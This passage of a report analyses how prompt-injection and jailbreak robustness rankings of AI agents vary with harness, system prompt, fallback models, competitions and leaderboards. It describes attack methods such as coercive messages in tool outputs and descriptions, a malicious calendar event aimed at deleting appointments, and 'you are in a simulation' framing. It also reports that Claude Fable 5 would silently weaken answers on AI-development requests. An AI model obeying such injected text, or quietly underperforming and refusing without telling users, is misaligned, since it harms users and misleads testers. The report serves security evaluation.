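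An attacker who can write in both places will use the one that works better. When Sakib and colleagues ranked each model by the higher of its two rates, only 15 pairs (19%) changed order from the ranking by tool outputs alone. Testing only tool outputs understated the higher rate by a median of 1.4 percentage points, but by 65.8 points for Gemini 3 Flash.

A model's weaker entry point in three of AgentDojo's task areas correctly predicted its weaker entry point in the fourth 77% of the time, compared with about 60% for always guessing the tool's output. This pattern may not hold in a different harness. In a small replication outside AgentDojo, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 kept the same weaker entry point. Llama 3.3 70B had been much more vulnerable to attacks in outputs, but in the replication attacks succeeded 25% of the time in outputs and 75% in descriptions.

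The entry point also changed which defences looked worthwhile. Repeating the user's request to the model cut the success rate of attacks in tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks in descriptions rose slightly, from 51.1% to 54.6%. A vendor that added this defence would score better on a test of tool outputs but remain exposed to attacks in descriptions, which succeed more often.

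All these attacks used variants of one message, which told the agent that a tool would silently corrupt its output unless the agent first did what the attacker wanted. Sakib and colleagues found that success varied even more with the attacker's goal than with the entry point, so a different message might produce different reversals.

### The same model with different instructions

The system prompt can change a model's behaviour just as much. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) asked 11 models to decide whether to follow the links in 2,000 invented emails, half of them phishing. The phishing emails were the kind that fool people, not prompt injections. Each model judged every email under ten system prompts, for a total of 220,000 decisions.

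Six of the prompts were ordinary descriptions of an assistant's job. One put security first, and another described a busy boss who values efficiency. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of the phishing emails with the security prompt and 97% with the efficiency prompt.

Litvak reports that for most models, a combined score (the share of phishing blocked minus the share of legitimate email blocked) varied across prompts by more than the 37-point spread between models. For missed phishing alone, the choice of model mattered more than the prompt on average. Averaged over the six prompts, the miss rate ranged from 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 67% for GPT-4o-mini (64 points). Averaged over the models, it ranged from 7% to 55% across prompts (48 points). The experiment therefore shows that the prompt can matter as much as the model, but it doesn't show that buyers can ignore the model.

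Much of the extra security came from blocking more email, legitimate or not. With the security prompt, the models missed only 7% of phishing but also blocked 57% of legitimate email. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best detection rate across the six prompts but blocked 70% of legitimate email. It ranked sixth on the combined score, while Gemini 3 Flash, which ranked fifth on detection, came first.

Giving every model the same prompt also doesn't make them equally cautious. One prompt told the models to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain, but allowed them to block an email whose domains matched if something else looked wrong. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 2.8% of legitimate emails, while DeepSeek v3.2 blocked 79.9%.

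Litvak also tuned prompts to the test. With a prompt that relied mainly on whether the sender's domain matched the link's, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of phishing and blocked only 3.8% of legitimate email. But the domains matched in 98.4% of the test's legitimate emails, an unusually high share. When he tried 100 legitimate emails whose domains differed, as when a colleague shares a Google Docs link, the model blocked 72 of them. A scammer can also register a domain for about $10 a year and use it for both the sender and the link. The model caught only 30.1% of phishing emails that did this.

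The experiment didn't fully isolate the system prompt, because the message accompanying each email also changed. A separate test on two Gemini models varied the system prompt and the message independently. A security-focused system prompt raised detection by 32 and 37 points, compared with 1 and 11 points for a security-focused message.

### The same model in a different harness

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested complete browser agents with a benchmark called StakeBench. The agents shopped in a simulated online store where an attacker had planted instructions in places such as product reviews. The study ran two agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, with each of two models, and tested each combination on 156 such cases, three times per case.

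| Browser agent | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | 41.67% | 68.59% | +26.92 points |
| BrowserUse | 52.99% | 53.85% | +0.86 points |

Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash made NanoBrowser much easier to hijack but made almost no difference to BrowserUse. As a result, NanoBrowser was the more secure of the two products with GPT-5 and the less secure with Gemini. Testing the models alone couldn't have predicted this.

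Part of the reason may be that BrowserUse worked badly with Gemini. The agent behaved erratically, for example by repeating the same steps, in 29% of runs with Gemini and 5% of runs with GPT-5. An agent that fails before it reaches a malicious review can't obey it. In a separate purchasing test, attacks on BrowserUse succeeded 70.8% of the time when it started from the shop's homepage and 97.2% when it started at the malicious text. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to agents that failed before they reached the attack. A better model could therefore make a browser agent look less secure because the agent would reach the attack more often.

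The 156 cases come from only 13 attack templates, so the exact gaps are less certain than 468 runs per combination would suggest. GPT-5 also judged the outcomes, including those of its own runs, though human annotators agreed with its verdicts on attack success about 91% of the time.

Other experiments found similar interactions. In *ClawSafety* (2026), the most effective attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the OpenClaw harness was a malicious skill file, which gives an agent instructions for a particular job. In the Nanobot harness, malicious emails were more effective (62.5%, against 50.0% for skill files). *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking rules, not security. One Qwen model ranked first of four when a second reviewer checked its work and last when it had to search for the rules. The confidence intervals of models next to each other in the ranking overlapped,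 so this is weaker evidence of a true reversal.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) shows that on programming benchmarks, which of two harnesses scores higher can depend on the model. Testers therefore can't recover a ranking of models by measuring each harness's effect once and subtracting it from every score.

The wording of an AI judge's instructions matters much less. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared six models under 12 wordings of those instructions. On average, only about one pair of models in 18 changed order between two wordings, and the safest and least safe models almost never changed rank. Large differences between models can survive a change in how testers mark the answers, but this is less likely when the attack enters somewhere else, a change that moved Gemini 3 Flash from second place to last.

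None of the three main experiments tested vendors' current best models. The newest model in Sakib and colleagues' study was GPT-5.4, and Litvak left out the slowest and most expensive models because companies were unlikely to use them for sorting email. All three experiments used simulated tasks and fixed attacks. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about today's products. The dependence on configuration is more likely to hold for those products, because it appeared with different models, tasks and kinds of attack. But if the best agents now resist nearly all fixed attacks, many reversals in their ranking will involve differences too small to matter.

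### When one product contains two models

A tester can record a product's settings and still not know which model answered. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came with classifiers that screened requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI model development. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they asked for a retry on the weaker model.

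*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports on tests of Fable 5 by independent organisations. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and Opus 4.8 sometimes took over halfway through. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to see which model had done the work.

The testers scored this differently. Artificial Analysis included the weaker model's answers in a single score. Vals AI published one set of scores that included those answers and another that counted refusals as failures. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when the weaker model's answers were included, but 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. On Vals AI's overall index, the two scores were almost the same (75.14% and 74.92%) because the classifiers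 flagged few of the tasks.

These were tests of ability, but security testers would face the same problem, and their attacks may be especially likely to trigger a cybersecurity classifier. Suppose the classifier flags a share r of the attack scenarios. Attacks succeed with probability p against the main model in the other scenarios, and with probability q against the fallback model in the flagged ones. The overall attack success rate is

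(1 − r)p + rq

With r = 30%, p = 5% and q = 10%, this comes to 6.5%. If the product refuses flagged requests instead of rerouting them, the rate is (1 − r)p, or 3.5%. If the tester leaves out the flagged scenarios, it is 5%. To use the 5% in a comparison, the tester would also have to leave out the same scenarios for rival products, since the flagged attacks may be unusually easy or hard.

A refusal lowers an agent's score on an ability test but improves its score on a security test, so security testers also need to run harmless tasks with the same classifier switched on.

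Testers can now see which model produced each API response because the response names it, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. But once a conversation has fallen back to another model, later requests in it can go straight to that model for about an hour. One flagged message early in a test can therefore determine which model receives an attack several turns later. Anthropic also says that users of its apps can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Testers therefore have to report how rerouting was set.

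The classifiers also change while the product's name stays the same, so a score from June may not describe the product customers were using in September. Soon after Fable 5's release, a writer for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker model. Shortly afterwards, the same question got a normal answer. In August 2026 Anthropic updated the biology classifier and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. By then the fallback model was Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

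The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that, according to the system card, Fable 5 would limit its effectiveness, without notifying the user, on requests about developing frontier AI models. After protests, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make those fallbacks visible too. Until then, an outside tester could not reliably tell the weakened answers from the model's ordinary mistakes.

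### Four rules for matching settings

To compare products from different vendors, a tester needs a rule for which settings count as equivalent. The four main options are the defaults each product ships with, the secure settings each vendor recommends, identical settings in one common harness, and settings that make the products equally useful or equally expensive.

The choice of rule can decide which vendor wins. Suppose Vendor C's agent often stops to ask the user for approval, and its model resists attacks fairly well. Vendor D's model is easier to fool, but D sells an excellent sandbox that customers have to switch on. The table gives invented attack success rates, with the share of harmless tasks completed in brackets.

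| Matching rule | Vendor C | Vendor D | Lower attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped defaults | 4% (60%) | 9% (80%) | C |
| Recommended secure settings | 3% (55%) | 1% (50%) | D |
| Common harness | 12% (75%) | 20% (75%) | C |
| Equal usefulness | 4% (60%) | 3% (60%) | D |

Testing products with their **shipped defaults** measures what customers get if they change nothing. This favours vendors like C, whose defaults are cautious, over vendors that expect a company's security team to configure the product. A vendor can exploit the rule by shipping so many approval prompts that users soon turn them off. A product may also have several defaults, as Fable 5 did in the apps and the API. A vendor that knows which one the tester will pick can strengthen only that one, as Ford reinforced only the F-150 cab it expected IIHS to crash.

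A test with each vendor's **recommended secure settings** measures how safe a customer can make a product, which may matter more to a company with its own security staff. Vendors with many optional controls do well on this test, but they can also recommend settings that hardly any customer would tolerate. One defence in Sakib and colleagues' study stopped every attack in tool outputs and tool descriptions by withholding tools from the model, but the share of harmless tasks the agents completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%. A tester therefore needs to publish the share of tasks completed, and ideally how many customers use the settings.

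Developers who build their own agents mainly want to know which model to start from, so a tester can run every model in **one common harness** with the same prompt, tools and permissions. This favours vendors that train resistance into the model and gives no credit for safeguards outside the model. It also favours models that suit the harness, and a vendor can train its model on that harness if it is public. StakeBench shows that relying on one harness can mislead, since a tester who used only BrowserUse would have concluded that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally secure. Adding more tasks doesn't solve this. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of its model rankings by at most about 0.10. Testing in several harnesses would at least show how much the order changes.

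To compare products at **equal cost or usefulness**, the tester adjusts each one until they all complete the same share of harmless tasks, or cost the same per task, then compares attack success. This shows how much security a customer gets for a given amount of work or money. It favours products with finely adjustable settings and, when cost is held equal, cheap models that can run extra checks within the same budget. A vendor could exploit it by tuning its agent to the harmless tasks, so that the agent still completes the required share under stricter safeguards, or by cutting its price around the time of the test.

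Litvak's results show how much this kind of matching can change a comparison. Over the six ordinary prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 96.9% of phishing and GPT-4o-mini caught 32.8%, but Claude also blocked far more legitimate email. With the domain-matching prompt, Claude caught 90.2% with a false alarm rate of 4.6%, and GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% with a rate of 3.8%. When scammers used the same domain for the sender and the link, Claude still caught 65.8% of their emails, while GPT-4o-mini caught 30.1%. A buyer who saw only the earlier domain-matching results might choose the cheaper model without knowing about this gap.

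## Attack competitions and independent leaderboards

The controlled experiments all used fixed attacks. In an attack competition, the organisers pay people to develop adaptive attacks. The security firm Gray Swan has run several such competitions with government institutes and AI labs. Other organisations publish leaderboards and add new models as they come out.

### Rules, prizes and judges

Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and all 22 models failed repeatedly across the 44 scenarios, according to Zou, Lin and colleagues' *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). In one scenario, a user asks a calendar assistant to find a sports event for the weekend. The attacker writes the description of one local event and tries to use it to make the assistant delete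 all the user's appointments for the year.

In many other scenarios, the competitor played the agent's user and attacked it in the chat. These direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for indirect ones. The published ranking of models combined both types of attack, so it didn't measure resistance to hijacking alone.

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* required competitors to write their attacks by hand and hid the models' names. Of the $171,800 in prizes, $131,000 depended on how many successful attacks a person made. A success against a weak agent generally counted as much as one against a strong agent, and speed broke ties, so competitors had a reason to start with the weak ones. A $300 bounty for the first person to break a given model on all of a week's targets gave them a reason to attack stronger agents too, but these bounties totalled only $25,800.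 Another $10,000 went to people who caught agents refusing harmless requests. Gray Swan reported that 161 people won money.

Automated judges gave instant verdicts, and the UK AI Security Institute reviewed appeals. The judges sometimes accepted attacks that met the wording of a target but not its purpose. One target was to make an agent speak French, which its instructions forbade, and a competitor passed by making it repeat "week-end" 100 times. Another was to make a sales agent knowingly overcharge for insulin. A competitor told the agent that the vials were ten times as concentrated, so the agent had no reason to think the price was unfair.

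The competition Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026 was smaller, with $40,000 in prizes, but all its attacks were indirect. Its 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools (18), write code (15) or operate a computer's screen (8). In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and an AI model scored how well the agent's final reply hid that action.

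Competitors could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded with 8,648, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The published rates, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, are percentages of all attempts. The 2025 competition's overall rate of 12.7% was a percentage of sessions, and only about 3.4% of its attempts succeeded. Comparing 12.7% in 2025 with 3.2% in 2026 would therefore wrongly suggest that agents had become four times as secure.

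### Uneven effort

The organisers of the 2026 competition asked vendors to switch off the filters that some run in front of their models, so the ranking compares models rather than finished products. They also disabled thinking, the reasoning a model does before it answers, on every model except Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the models weren't all tested under the same conditions. When the researchers later ran Kimi K2 both ways, a set of known attacks succeeded 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without. If thinking also protects other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro came last even though it had an advantage over the models tested without thinking.

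A larger problem is that competitors chose their own targets. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a model's success rate depends heavily on where a few experts spent their time. Dziemian and colleagues reply that 130 to 160 people attacked most of the models, that models with more attackers didn't have higher success rates, and that the models' ranking stayed much the same throughout.

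That is good evidence that the seventeenfold gap between first and last place is real, even though the number of attackers doesn't measure their skill. It is weaker evidence for smaller differences, such as the one between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%).

A model that enters late can also face better-prepared attackers. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the measured success rate of attacks against it. By then, competitors could have started with attacks that had already worked on other models.

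### Attacks that work on other models

To measure how well attacks transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and ran them against every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues found the same tendency in 2025, and also found that attacks often transfer between models from the same developer.

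Attack text that beats the strongest model often beats the others too. Attacks collected from weak models are too easy a test for strong ones.

The estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 depend on only 44 attacks, some of which may be variations on one idea. One competitor wrote all 63 attacks in the competition's most versatile group. In these attacks, the competitor told the agent that it was inside a simulation, and they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had spent more time on one model and less on another, the two models' scores could have changed noticeably.

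Rerunning the collected attacks also disadvantages models that took part in the competition, because the set includes attacks that people developed on those models. About 67 attacks, or 2.5% of the set, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. At least half of the 44 attacks developed on it worked again, making up at least about a third of the 67. Without them, its attack success rate would be 1.7% or lower.

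Of the attacks in the set, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the competition, and 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The set includes 344 attacks that people had developed on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even if all 344 had worked again, excluding them would lower the success rate against that model only to about 37%. These attacks therefore explain only part of the gap, and Gemini 3 Pro resisted the set much better.

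### Who designed the test and who got the attacks

Gray Swan hosted the 2026 competition, built the benchmark and wrote the paper. Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.5 came first, proposed the competition and made suggestions on its design and the paper. Meta helped develop the scenarios, the British and American government institutes commented on the scoring, and OpenAI commented on the paper. All these organisations have employees among the paper's authors, but Google, whose model came last, does not.

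Gray Swan also does business with the companies it ranks. It named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform when it announced raising $40 million (*Latest News*). It also offers the competition platform to labs that want to test models before release (*Test Safety at Scale*).

There is no sign that these ties changed the scores. Each competitor saw the models under random names, and a program checked the agent's actions in nearly all the scenarios. Meta and Amazon also collaborated on the scenarios, yet Amazon's Nova models and the open-weight models, which include Meta's SecAlign, were generally easier to hijack. But a lab that helps design the scenarios learns early which kinds of attack to expect.

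After the competition, each participating lab received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, while the two government institutes received all the attacks. Dziemian explains that labs can use their share to train defences, and that the rest is held out for future tests. Participating labs can therefore prepare for the next round with material that outsiders don't have, although this doesn't show how much such training helps against new attacks.

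The held-out attacks are also least useful for testing the strongest model. Anthropic received the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5. It didn't receive the attacks on rivals' closed models, but those rarely work on Claude Opus 4.5. For example, attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 succeeded against it only 1% to 5% of the time. To find out whether a successor is more secure, a tester needs people to develop new attacks against it.

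Gray Swan has continued to run new rounds, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. In October it relaunched the platform with $300,000 in prizes, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. The Beam report also describes a three-week contest against the agent harnesses that vendors ship, which are closer to what customers use than a model with its filters off. Reflection, the developer of Beam, is sponsoring the contest with other labs, and its own model is among those being tested.

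### What the standing leaderboards measure

PromptArmor, a company that works on AI vendor risk, runs *FrontierBreach*, the leaderboard closest to the buyer's question. It measures how often attacks hijack an agent during long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The company adapts these attacks from ones its researchers have found in the real world. In November 2026 the table covered 22 models, with attack success rates from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5.

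PromptArmor ran every model at medium reasoning effort, but one vendor's "medium" may involve far more reasoning than another's. The table doesn't include Gemini 4 Neon or GPT-6.2 Astra, although Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had results for both by mid-November. That tracker covers 17 benchmarks, including tests for cheating by agents and help with chemical weapons, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private.

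FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures misuse, where the model's own user wants help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports what it would cost to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. FAR.AI built a tool that combines known tricks and ran several hundred thousand prompts.

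Finding a universal jailbreak, one that worked in every area, cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. An expert might spend less, because the estimates assume a low-effort attacker. The results date from July 2026, and FrontierBreach already lists newer models from all four vendors.

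Two companies that sell protection for AI systems, F5 and Cisco, also rank models. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) give one score for common jailbreaks and prompt injections and another, the Agentic Resistance Score, for agents in multi-step attacks. F5 updates the tables monthly, most recently in August 2026, but does not seem to rerun the tests each time, since Microsoft's Phi-4 had the same agent score, 87.34, in every table from October 2025 to June 2026.

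F5's top-ten lists can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 5 led the agent table in July with 98.26 but was missing in August, when the tenth-place score was 83.09. A reader can't tell whether its score fell too low to make the list or F5 left it out. Phi-4 ranked seventh in August, although it averaged only 4.9% on ability tests. It may look secure partly because it can't carry out complicated instructions, including an attacker's.

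Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for Cisco, using both single-message attacks and longer conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Many of the attacks tried to elicit forbidden content, such as hate speech. The study left out the filters and instructions that surround a model in a finished product. Cisco keeps a separate leaderboard that it updates as it tests more models.

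The *AI Risk Quadrant* (AIRQ), on the website of the security company Adversa, assesses whole products from public evidence, without attacking them. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, scored 100 agents on how exposed they are, how much damage they could do if hijacked, and how good their defences are. The combined score also rewards capability, so a narrow but well-defended agent can score poorly.

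The June 2026 edition reports that 83% of claimed defences aren't publicly verifiable, though they may still work. Neelou told Help Net Security that verification meant evidence from public sources, not vendors' confidential documents (*Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*). The method therefore favours vendors that publish more. Known vulnerabilities count against an agent, so the method can also favour agents that few researchers have examined, as Neelou and colleagues acknowledge. It is useful for deciding what to ask a vendor, but it can't show how often attacks succeed.

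Most of these publishers have something to sell. A company that sells protection gains when buyers think every model is weak, so it has a reason to make all attack success rates look high, but no obvious reason to favour one vendor. PromptArmor, for example, advertises that its attacks succeed more often on leading models than anyone else's do. Gray Swan could have a reason to favour some vendors, because some of those it ranks are its customers. FAR.AI also has an interest, since its results support the minimum standard for safeguards that it published with them.

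### Whether the rankings agree

Few models appear on more than one leaderboard, because the publishers test at different times. For the models that do, the rankings agree on some large differences but disagree on many smaller ones.

| Models compared | One test, safest first | Another test, safest first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 | FAR.AI: GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 | PromptArmor: GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 |
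| Claude Opus 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite | Dziemian and colleagues: Opus, Nova | Conley and Chang, longer conversations: Nova, Opus |
| Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5 | Dziemian and colleagues: Opus, Sonnet, Haiku | F5 Labs, agent score, August 2026: Haiku, Opus, Sonnet |

The agreement in the first row is only partial. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two strongest models in FAR.AI's test, but 33.3% of attacks on it succeeded in FrontierBreach, which put it level with Grok 4.7 in the middle of that ranking. The two tests measure different abilities. A model can refuse to help its user build a weapon and still obey a malicious instruction in a spreadsheet, so a buyer can't use a misuse ranking to choose an agent that resists hijacking.

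Results also depend on whether the attack is a single message or a longer conversation. In Cisco's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate for single messages (2.19%), but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest in longer conversations (7.89%, compared with 11.16% for Opus). Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 18.10% for single messages to 73.35% in longer conversations. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its rate in longer conversations by almost 45 percentage points, so two leaderboards that used different settings could easily report different results for that model.

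Results on the same leaderboard can also change over time. In March 2026, F5's agent score ranked the three Claude 4.5 models in the same order as Gray Swan's competition, with Opus first, Sonnet second and Haiku third, but by August Haiku led the three. On F5's other score, Qwen3.5-122B fell from 91.03 to 73.31 between May and June. F5 has added new attacks to its tests before, and another such addition may explain the fall better than a sudden weakness in the model. If so, scores from different months aren't comparable.

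Vendors also improve their models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was last of 13 in Gray Swan's competition, and Gemini 4 Carbon is first of 22 in FrontierBreach. The two tests differ too much to show how much Gemini improved, but a buyer who still avoided it because of the earlier result would be using outdated information.

### How much a rank can tell

FrontierBreach gives a 95% margin of error for each attack success rate. Its leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, has a rate of 2.4% ± 2.2 points, and Gemini 4 Argon is second with 4.3% ± 2.9 points. If the two results are independent, the margin for the difference is the square root of 2.2² + 2.9², or about 3.6 points. The difference is only 1.9 points, so the table doesn't show which model is more secure.

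A difference between two rates can be statistically significant even when their margins of error overlap. Third-placed GPT-6 Astra's rate is 7.6% ± 3.8 points, so its range of 3.8% to 11.4% overlaps with Gemini 4 Carbon's range of 0.2% to 4.6%. But the difference between them is 5.2 ± 4.4 points, a range that excludes zero.

Telling two very secure agents apart takes a large test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about this many independent trials per agent:

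n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 2% and 4%, n is about 1,140. FrontierBreach seems to have used far fewer trials. Every rate in its table fits a whole number of successes out of 210, such as 5 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 9 for Gemini 4 Argon. The table also gives "k=5", so the 210 trials may be 42 scenarios that PromptArmor ran five times each.

Five runs of one scenario usually provide less information than single runs of five different scenarios, because an attack that works once is likely to work again. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, N runs in groups of k are worth only

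N / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent trials. With 210 runs in groups of five, that is 210 if ρ is 0, 70 if it is 0.5, and 42 if all five runs always have the same result. Gemini 4 Carbon's five successes could be one scenario that fails every time or five that each failed once.

PromptArmor's margins of error match the standard formula for about 190 independent trials, for models at the top, middle and bottom of the table. If the 210 trials are different scenarios, the published margins are about right. If they are repeats of 42 scenarios, PromptArmor seems to have counted the repeats as independent, which makes its margins too narrow. In that case, a correlation of only about 0.1 between repeats of the same scenario would make the difference between Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra statistically insignificant.

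Because both agents faced the same scenarios, a tester can recover some precision by comparing their results on each one. This helps most when the agents tend to fail on the same scenarios.

Cisco's ranking has a similar problem. It includes 6,986 attacks spread over 1,456 longer conversations, so each model faced about 466 attacks in roughly 97 conversations. Even if all 466 were independent, Nova 2 Lite's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 would be 3.3 ± 3.8 points. Attacks within a conversation are probably related, which makes the true margin of error even wider.

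The ten models in eighth to seventeenth place on FrontierBreach have rates between 30.0% and 39.0%. The difference between the first and last of these ten is within the margin of error even if all the trials were independent. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5 are in fourth and fifth place with the same rate, 10.0%. Grok 4.5, at 91.4%, is so far behind the leaders that no plausible correction would close the gap.

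## Vendors' own figures and a commissioned test against a rival

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that reports the model's test results. Buyers turn to these cards because leaderboards cover only some models and can lag behind releases. In spring 2026 the news site VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection, and no two had measured the same thing.

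| Developer and product | What it tested | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, coding, computer use and other tools | In the browser, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors to outside services, using known attacks | Robustness score of 0.963 |
| Google, Gemini 3 | No published test | "Increased resistance", with no rate |
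| Meta, LlamaFirewall | Two filters on AgentDojo's 97 tasks | Attack success fell from 17.6% to 1.75% |

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 by replaying attacks it already knew against one kind of tool, while Anthropic had professional attackers make ten attempts against Opus 4.8 in each of 129 web environments. Subtracting OpenAI's score from one gives an attack success rate of 3.7%. Compared directly with Anthropic's figure, that makes GPT-5.5 look more than eight times as hard to hijack as Opus 4.8. But the order reversed when Gray Swan ran the same attacks against both models. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8.

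Anthropic's figure looked worst largely because its test was hardest. If buyers penalize vendors for poor results on hard tests, every vendor has a reason to run easier ones.

Results for a single model can differ just as much. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave an attack success rate of zero after 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer's screen, the rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, VentureBeat reported in an earlier comparison. The meaning of "with safeguards" also changes. In July, Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 a browser rate of 0.08% with its strongest safeguards, compared with 0.5% in the spring.

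According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI dropped the connectors test because recent models had nearly perfect scores. It now uses attacks from GPT-Red, an AI model it built to attack its other models. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%. But OpenAI also uses this kind of automated attacker to train its models, so the test may overstate how well they resist other attackers.

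Results for the three GPT-5.6 models give some reason to suspect this. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own results, and Anthropic's July card reports Gray Swan's.

| Model | OpenAI's test, average attack success | Gray Swan's test, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
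| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The two tests rank the three models in opposite orders. That would happen by chance one time in six, the gaps in OpenAI's test are small, and the tests count success differently. Still, a buyer who chose Luna because of OpenAI's figures would have picked the model that did worst in Gray Swan's test.

In the next generation, Sol was ahead of Luna on OpenAI's test too. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, citing the blog CellCog, reports 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna. Attacks succeeded about 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against GPT-6 Astra, so a buyer needs to know which "GPT-6" a product contains.

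### One shared benchmark

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results from Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark, which grew out of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. In July 2026 Anthropic compared its own models with rivals' on a version with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on many models. By September the benchmark had 37 scenarios and about 1,800 attacks, and each company published new results.

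The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. A dash means the cards give no figure for that model. In the September column, the figures for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI, and the rest come from Anthropic.

| Model | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
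| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quoted the July figures as a sign that developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks, although he considers prevention impossible in the general case.

By September, however, the rates for Opus 5 and Fable 5 had more than doubled. The new scenarios and attacks are a more likely cause than the classifiers Anthropic had switched on, which pass some requests to an older model. The classifiers seem to have mattered little on this benchmark. For Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that the older model answered and in four of the 5,471 that Fable answered itself. The September rates for Opus 5 and Astra differed by less than a factor of two, but someone who compared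 Astra's September rate with Opus 5's July rate would conclude that Astra was four times as easy to hijack.

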